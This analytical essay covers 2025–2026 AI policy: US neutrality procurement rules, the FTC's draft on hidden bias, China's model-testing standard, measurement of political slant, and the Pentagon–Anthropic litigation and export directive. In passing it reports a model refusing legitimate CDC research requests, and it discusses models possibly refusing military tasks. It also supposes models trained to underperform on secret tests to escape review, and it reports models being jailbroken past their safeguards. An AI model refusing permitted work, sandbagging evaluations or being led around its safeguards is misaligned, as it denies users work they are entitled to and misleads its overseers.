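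Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. The order does not mention this, though it was an obvious case for comparison. Favoritism toward Musk probably doesn't explain the omission, because he and Trump had fallen out by then. It seems more likely that the drafters were only interested in bias from the left.

The guidance that implements the order is milder. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December by the White House budget office, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". A vendor must hand over its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and help materials for users, and it must give users a way to complain about biased answers. An agency may ask for more, including:

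- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything;
- the kinds of output the company's filters block;
- the results of the vendor's own bias tests;
- any changes the company made to comply with the rules of a government other than the U.S. federal one.

The last item would apply both to a Chinese company that had adjusted its model for Beijing and to an American company that had adjusted its model for Colorado.

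The guidance sets no pass mark. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it only requires information and does not forbid agencies to buy any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for hardly examining existing contracts. The guidance also exempts national security systems, lets agencies choose not to apply it to free open-source models, and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. A company can apparently keep its model's slant if it discloses it, because the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle through disclosure. This is evidence against the fear that the order forces companies to adopt the president's opinions.

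Individual agencies have the power to misuse the order. Every agency that buys a model has to apply the principles, as the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to do in May. Each agency decides how many documents it needs and whether a bad answer breaches the contract. If the vendor does not correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. An official who disliked one company could ask it for everything on the list and ask its rival for the minimum without breaking the guidance. This could easily go unnoticed because the guidance does not require agencies to publish what they asked for.

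### Hidden bias as deception

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, published a draft policy statement on AI models that anyone can buy, not just those the government buys. Trump had told the FTC to write the statement in his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

The commission, which enforces a ban on deceptive business conduct, argues that people expect chatbots to try to give accurate answers, partly because companies advertise them that way, so a company misleads users if it secretly sets up a model to pursue some other goal. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, those other goals include ideological ones, as well as avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal risk. To avoid the charge, a company would have to dispel, clearly and conspicuously, the idea that the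 system is "designed to give the best answer possible".

The principle is reasonable. A company that promises a neutral assistant and secretly instructs it to favor one party has lied to its customers, and the lie is equally bad whichever party it favors. The proposal would also require less of companies than the Fairness Doctrine required of broadcasters, because they would not have to present opposing views. Openly socialist and openly nationalist chatbots would both be legal.

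Ideology is hard to tell from ordinary caution. If a company trains its model not to joke about religion, it will call that a guardrail, and somebody else will call it ideology. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* reprints a mock-enthusiastic public comment whose writer noted that the draft forbids undisclosed "ideological objectives" but permits "prudent guardrails". The writer could find no difference between them except the values a company pursues.

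The draft's examples also come from one political side. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, quotes the draft's example of a company that distorts answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". In its press release, the FTC accuses a Colorado law of coercing companies into serving the state's ideology. Moriarty (2026) responds in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the original law did not expressly require biased models. It required measures against algorithmic discrimination, and the state has since replaced it.

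The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law could be in trouble with the commission, because obeying a state law does not excuse deceiving customers. Moriarty thinks the draft makes no serious argument for overriding state rules, although Trump's order asked for one, and instead gives the federal government a fairly aggressive new theory for policing the companies itself.

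Groups on the left and right objected to the proposal. Free Press (2026), a media reform group, attacked the idea that a system is "presumptively deceptive" if it departs from an official version of accuracy without disclosing it, and argued that the First Amendment bars officials from deciding what is true. EFF, a digital rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the commission that state AI laws threaten free speech but urged it to use its own power with restraint.

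The commission voted 2–0 to publish the draft, and in September Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* still described it as a proposal. The first enforcement cases would be the best evidence of the commission's motives. Much of the suspicion would fade if the commission pursued a chatbot that secretly favored the president's party as readily as one that secretly favored the Democrats.

### China's test

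China does not claim to be neutral between political views. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to respect "core socialist values" and avoid forbidden content, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) summarizes them. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also pass an evaluation and register. A model that generates arguments for ending Communist Party rule is supposed to fail the evaluation. So the useful question about fairness is whether two companies with equally compliant models would get the same result.

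China's national standard for testing AI models took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, a category that covers inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and separatism, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information. Much of this would be uncontroversial anywhere, and the state argues that a fast-growing industry needs a safety baseline.

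A tester builds three banks of questions and draws a sample from each.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Does the model refuse what it must? | 500 questions covering the 17 risks about socialist values and discrimination | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
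| Does the model answer what it must? | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test matters most for politics because it stops a cautious company from training its chatbot to change the subject whenever anyone mentions the government. The chatbot has to discuss China's political system, and an answer that harms the national image counts as a failure in the safety test. A company therefore does best if its model readily gives the approved answer.

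One weakness of the safety test is that it pools all the risks. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the eight socialist-values risks, or 400 out of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would then include about 200 of them. Since a model may fail 100 questions in all, it could get half of those 200 wrong and still pass if it made no other mistakes. Reviewers might not tolerate that in practice, but the standard can produce odd results even if they are strict. A model that refuses exactly 95 percent of forbidden questions over the long run would still fall below that rate in more than four out of ten random samples of 300. Whether a borderline company gets another try could then depend on the official handling its case.

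More than twenty companies helped draft the standard, including Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, alongside state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard seems to place only a modest burden on newcomers, although Stigler would have expected established companies to write rules that hurt them. One person writing 20 good questions a day would need about 150 working days to fill the three banks, which is manageable for most AI companies, although they have to refresh the banks at least monthly. The companies that drafted the standard probably gained more from learning how officials think about borderline answers than from any burden on newcomers. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the strictest parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

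### Who gets through

Under China's system, a company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model must file it with the national internet regulator, while an app that only calls a model someone else has filed just has to register with a local office. Tools used only by a company's own staff are generally outside the system, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that advises foreign firms.

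According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 filings by the end of 2025, so 497 services completed filing in the next ten months, more than in all of 2025. ABC Color warns that these are not counts of models or companies. Still, officials who wanted to reserve the market for a few favored companies would hardly have let so many services in.

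The notice does not list how many companies applied, how many failed or how long each one waited. Anyone who suspects Chinese officials of favoritism can therefore examine only the approvals, whereas critics of the American airline board could also count the failed applications.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records from China's AI registries and found that private companies, not the state, drive development. This is only mild evidence against favoritism toward state firms in approvals, because a state firm that nobody wanted to use might never have applied. She also found that AI companies cluster in certain places, where local governments compete for them with public money. Companies file through the local internet office, so officials in those cities have a reason to help local firms get approved, though it is unknown whether they do.

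The registry also lists families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The standard calls for companies to reassess their own models after important updates, which leaves much of the continuing political supervision to the companies. Those that officials trust may benefit from this more than those they distrust.

Foreign companies face extra hurdles. Sabio writes that an overseas company may discover late that its model or corporate structure cannot support the process. According to a November headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), however, Apple's AI service, which had already filed, had completed the process for tablets and laptops too. This shows that a foreign brand can pass, but not whether foreign companies wait longer than Chinese ones.

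### How researchers measure political slant

The American guidance mentions tests that use pairs of political prompts but does not prescribe one. In such a test, a researcher asks a model to argue opposing sides of an issue, for example by writing one essay in favor of stricter gun laws and another in favor of looser ones, and compares the responses.

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. An AI model graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in 95 and 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the grader, so it could have favored its own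 models. But two competitors' models scored higher, and Anthropic published the materials so that others could repeat the test.

In a paired test, the choice of pairs determines what counts as neutral. Equal treatment is appropriate for opposing views on gun laws, but not for the question of whether astronauts landed on the moon. Other claims fall in between, such as that humans cause most of the current global warming, which one party accepts and the other tends to dispute. A tester who includes this claim in a pair will penalize a model for following the scientific evidence, while one who leaves it out has already judged the matter settled. The order's two principles can conflict here, because a truthful answer may please one party more than the other.

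OpenAI defined neutrality differently in its own study a month earlier, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Models lost points for stating political opinions as their own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's slant. A chatbot that enthusiastically agreed with every user would treat both sides alike but still score badly.

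OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most questions to chatbots aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones.

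Refusal rates are simpler to measure, because a tester can send requests from both sides and count how often the model declines. In Anthropic's study, Sonnet 4.5 declined 3 percent of the time and Llama 4 declined 9 percent. The count is hard to dispute, but comparing the two sides is fair only if their requests are equally objectionable. Suppose 2 of 100 real requests from left-wing users contain a slur, as do 10 of 100 from right-wing users. A model that refuses only the requests with slurs will have refusal rates of 2 and 10 percent, and will look biased even though it applied the same rule to everyone. The tester could remove the requests with slurs, but then she is deciding which political speech is normal enough to count. The Chinese standard avoids this problem because the state decides which questions deserve a refusal.

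In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw it less strongly. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, raters noticed less slant. This pattern, noticed by both parties, is better evidence for the worry behind Trump's order than any of the order's own examples, which were single failures.

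Raters judge how far an answer is from their own idea of the center, so the result depends on who they are. Suppose that on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), Democrats rate an answer +0.2 and Republicans rate it −0.4. On a panel with equal numbers of each, the answer averages −0.1, slightly left. If two-thirds of the panel are Democrats, the average is zero and the same answer counts as neutral. A panel of Germans or Brazilians would probably give it a different score. Raters also judge how an answer sounds, so they may rate a true statement as partisan.

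### Which parts outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a public chatbot can send it paired prompts and count refusals. Outsiders can also deal with much of the dispute over where the political middle lies by letting each side write its own prompts. If conservatives and liberals write separate sets of pairs and a model favors the left on both, the finding does not depend on who chose the questions. If the two sets give different results, everyone can see which questions caused the difference. Factual errors like the Viking pictures can be checked from outside too, since a reporter can reproduce them in a few minutes unless the company has fixed the model.

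Outside testing works less well for the model a government buys. The agency may use its own system prompt, and the guidance explicitly mentions tools that let customers add their own instructions. If the agency does this, outsiders can learn little about the government's version by testing the public one. They would need the agency's instructions or access to its system. The problem is similar in China, where anyone can put the standard's categories of questions to a released model but cannot tell from the official notices how it scored in its review.

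Outsiders cannot tell from a chatbot's answers why officials acted on them. If an agency dropped one company's model for treating 10 percent of pairs unevenly but kept a rival's that treated 30 percent unevenly, that would be a strong sign of favoritism. The public would need both scores and both decisions to see it, and the American guidance does not require agencies to publish the scores or the decisions.

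## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: two courts, two findings about motive

An agency can drop a chatbot under the neutrality guidance without telling the public why. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in early 2026 left a much fuller record, because the president and the defense secretary announced it on social media and the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the government, and the two judges in the majority found no link between the exclusion and the company's speech.

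### From clearance to ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts, most of which are undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months, gave it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that attack people without a human decision. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development.

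In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first use, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

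The government had a serious objection. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and an unelected company was proposing to add its own limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer under missile attack would not want to have to call a company first.

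In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. That month an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. RedState reports that press articles Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But he also published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies, and discussed the subject in a New York Times interview.

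On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

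The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and told his department to designate it. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" and that the decision was "final". On 3 March he made the designation formal under two different laws.

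### Two laws about sabotage

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its sensitive systems, even when they are built into what other contractors sell. Congress passed the first of the two laws, known as Section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that imported technology might carry malicious code. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Congress may have let the secretary skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor because a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to attend a hearing.

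The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the threat more broadly. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the threat can come from "any person". Besides sabotage and malicious code, the law covers the risk that someone will extract data from a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to fight the two designations separately.

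### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

The Pentagon's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael's main concern was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the model can be changed only by replacing it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test first. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

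The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The dispute had begun with a claim about what a product could do and had become a vetting of interests, a judgment about whom the company would serve. Michael's evidence included the company's public statements. He wrote that Anthropic had used the talks for its "own public relations" and was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated these passages and the social media posts as direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive, the first step of the test from the schoolteacher Doyle's case.

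At the second step, the government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years while clearing and praising the company. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. That implies that signing would not have removed the risk, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, since it would have let Anthropic settle the matter by signing.

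Lin also thought that officials had not behaved like people who feared a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the product. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. (An export order in June opened a separate dispute.)

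The threat and the email are good evidence that the sabotage theory was a pretext, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's speech. Neither fits Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose model might contain hidden backdoors, since nobody would want to force a saboteur to deliver. But both can be explained without retaliation. A customer that badly needs a product and distrusts its supplier's conditions may be tempted to use compulsion, and if the danger was Anthropic's refusal to sign, it made sense to keep negotiating.

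In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He agreed that national security concerns must not prevent judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

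The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that argument a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a supplier can be unreliable in war without being hostile. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had already refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure what Anthropic thought its terms allowed.

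Katsas accepted that Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed. But the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him. Each new version would come from a company that had declared two limits and could train its models to follow them. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

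Suppose Claude helped run a missile defense system that has to fire faster than a person can decide. Anthropic and the Pentagon might disagree in good faith about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare. If a new version of Claude had learned Anthropic's answer, the crew might find out only when it refused to fire. Testing reduces this danger but does not remove it. If a model refuses nothing in 1,000 trials, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The same uncertainty applies to other companies' models, which also learn to refuse some requests, so it is a better argument for caution about AI in weapons than for singling out Anthropic. Anthropic differed in that it had said openly that it would insist on its limits.

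On the speech claim, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that exclusion did the company real harm, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January and acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's post "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government acted lawfully, and that most of the post was about the contract anyway.

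The ultimatum is the majority's best evidence. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't sign, so the refusal can't have been what first gave him the idea. But the essay, the interview and weeks of press coverage came before the ultimatum, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. A comparison with a company that refused the same term but said nothing to the press would settle the question, but the record includes no such company.

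Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought words like "sabotage" in the 2018 law showed that "manipulate" meant something deceptive, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her reading of the law was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, so she did not reach the question of retaliation. Of the four judges who ruled on the two designations, one found retaliation, two found none and one gave no view.

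The judges split on motive by the party of the president who appointed them, since Joe Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson was also appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush, and had sat on the panel that refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI in wartime.

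### How both rulings can stand

Legally, the rulings are compatible. The 2010 law covers only risks from an adversary, while the 2018 law covers risks from "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. In the majority's view, the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The courts also gave the Pentagon different amounts of latitude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. Lin accepted that she owed deference on national security, but she wanted some concrete reason to think Anthropic would tamper with its model.

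The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, based largely on the same memorandum, so it would be strange if one were retaliation and the other had nothing to do with speech.

The findings differ partly because Lin was also judging much broader measures. A disputed clause about weapons and surveillance might explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it does not explain why the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to stop using it. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for the government-wide ban but much more evenly balanced for the exclusion from the Pentagon's systems.

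### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Both sides agree that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic for almost any reason. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her orders do not require it to use Claude. The dispute is over the Pentagon's other actions.

| Measure | Whom it would stop from using or buying Claude | Result in court |
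|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract in the ordinary way | The Pentagon | Nobody disputes the power |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Lin blocked it as retaliation |
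| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any company with military business, in all its work | Government conceded that it had no legal basis, and Lin blocked it |

A customer that distrusts a product can stop buying it and can bar contractors from using it in their work for that customer, but it has no business controlling what they use in their other work. The exclusion under the 2018 law broadly keeps to that limit. Hegseth's post, on its face, went beyond it and would have made a truck manufacturer with an army contract stop using Claude to write advertisements for its family cars.

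The Pentagon had a reason to do more than cancel its own contract, because Claude could still reach its systems inside another contractor's software. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with companies the government has barred, and she found no explanation in the record of why those rules were inadequate. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into how every contractor used Claude. That reason is administratively sensible, but it would justify excluding any supplier whose software is widely used.

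The majority's reading of the 2018 law gives future secretaries wide discretion. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, then most companies that sell AI to the government manipulate their models, and the secretary can decide which of them is a security risk. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This is somewhat overstated, because the secretary must still find a risk to national security that he cannot reasonably reduce by milder means. But a court that asks only whether the finding was reasonable will seldom overturn it.

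Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. An Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Those losses had not fully happened, because Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they were announced.

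The court record contains no sign that a competitor asked for Anthropic's exclusion. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did technology trade associations, some of whose members feared similar treatment. The case looks much more like alleged political misuse than regulatory capture.

### The five questions

The Pentagon published its demand in Hegseth's January memorandum, which applied the "any lawful use" clause to all AI suppliers. Officials had already been pressing Anthropic to accept such a term for months. But the Pentagon had published no rule that a supplier who refused would count as a security risk. Anthropic learned of that consequence from Hegseth in person, three days before the deadline.

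Other vendors are poor comparisons for Anthropic, because Hegseth told Amodei that they "have never raised" such concerns. OpenAI could be a useful exception. In a memorandum to his staff that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". If that layer could make a model refuse a military request, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a risk for which it excluded Anthropic. There was no inconsistency if Amodei was right that the layer did little. Outsiders would need to see the terms of the deal to know which was the case.

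The Pentagon's departures from procedure are the clearest evidence against it. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment instead, and later explained that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI. The 2010 law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but the six identical letters Hegseth sent discussed none.

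The Pentagon skipped advance notice by claiming urgency under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic later put its objections to Hegseth, who rejected them on 3 June. This reasoning is the weakest part of the majority's opinion. Hegseth had publicly called the decision final in February, so his refusal to reverse it in June is weak evidence of what he would have decided if he had heard the objections first.

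Officials said far more in public than careful officials usually do. In their posts, Trump and Hegseth both complained that Anthropic was trying to dictate to the military, and both described the company in political terms. Neither mentioned hidden flaws, sabotage or software that might fail. This undermines the reasons given in Michael's memorandum, but it doesn't show whether the officials were angrier about the refusal or about the publicity.

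Independent review has worked in part. Anthropic saw the basis for the designation under the 2010 law only after it sued, and the government then abandoned its central technical claim. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observes that the government only had to win once. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, while the Pentagon can keep telling contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

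Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

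## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the secret review that followed

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the White House was preparing to review powerful new AI models from any company. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the review and described it as voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end foreigners' access to its two newest models, and the company took the models offline for everyone.

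### The June order

Officials were responding to a real change in what AI could do. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That skill helps banks repair their systems and criminals break into them, so it matters who gets such a model first.

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose these partners, which receive the model early partly to protect critical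 infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, and the order doesn't limit how long.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. If so, industry pressure weakened the rule, as most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared.

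The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means that the section creates no power to license, but the provision does not restrict powers that officials already hold under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he revoked. But a company could tell from its own computing records whether Biden's reporting rule covered it, whereas under Trump's order it has to ask. There is a good argument for the newer approach, since the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Officials also have reason to keep the test questions secret, because companies could train their models to do badly on them to escape review.

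### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and block them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organizations could use it, for defending computer systems.

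On Thursday, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that the models could be jailbroken, or made to do what their safeguards are meant to prevent. The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a filing in a later lawsuit.

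The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

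The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license. Officials had often used this power to restrict chip shipments to particular buyers in China, but never against every foreigner in the world.

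An essay in the Harvard Law Review found that the export rules did not fit access to a model well. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden administration's rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it.

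On 26 June the department let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick told the company that a license was "no longer required", in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreigners had needed a federal license to use an American chatbot for 18 days, starting less than three weeks after the president disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

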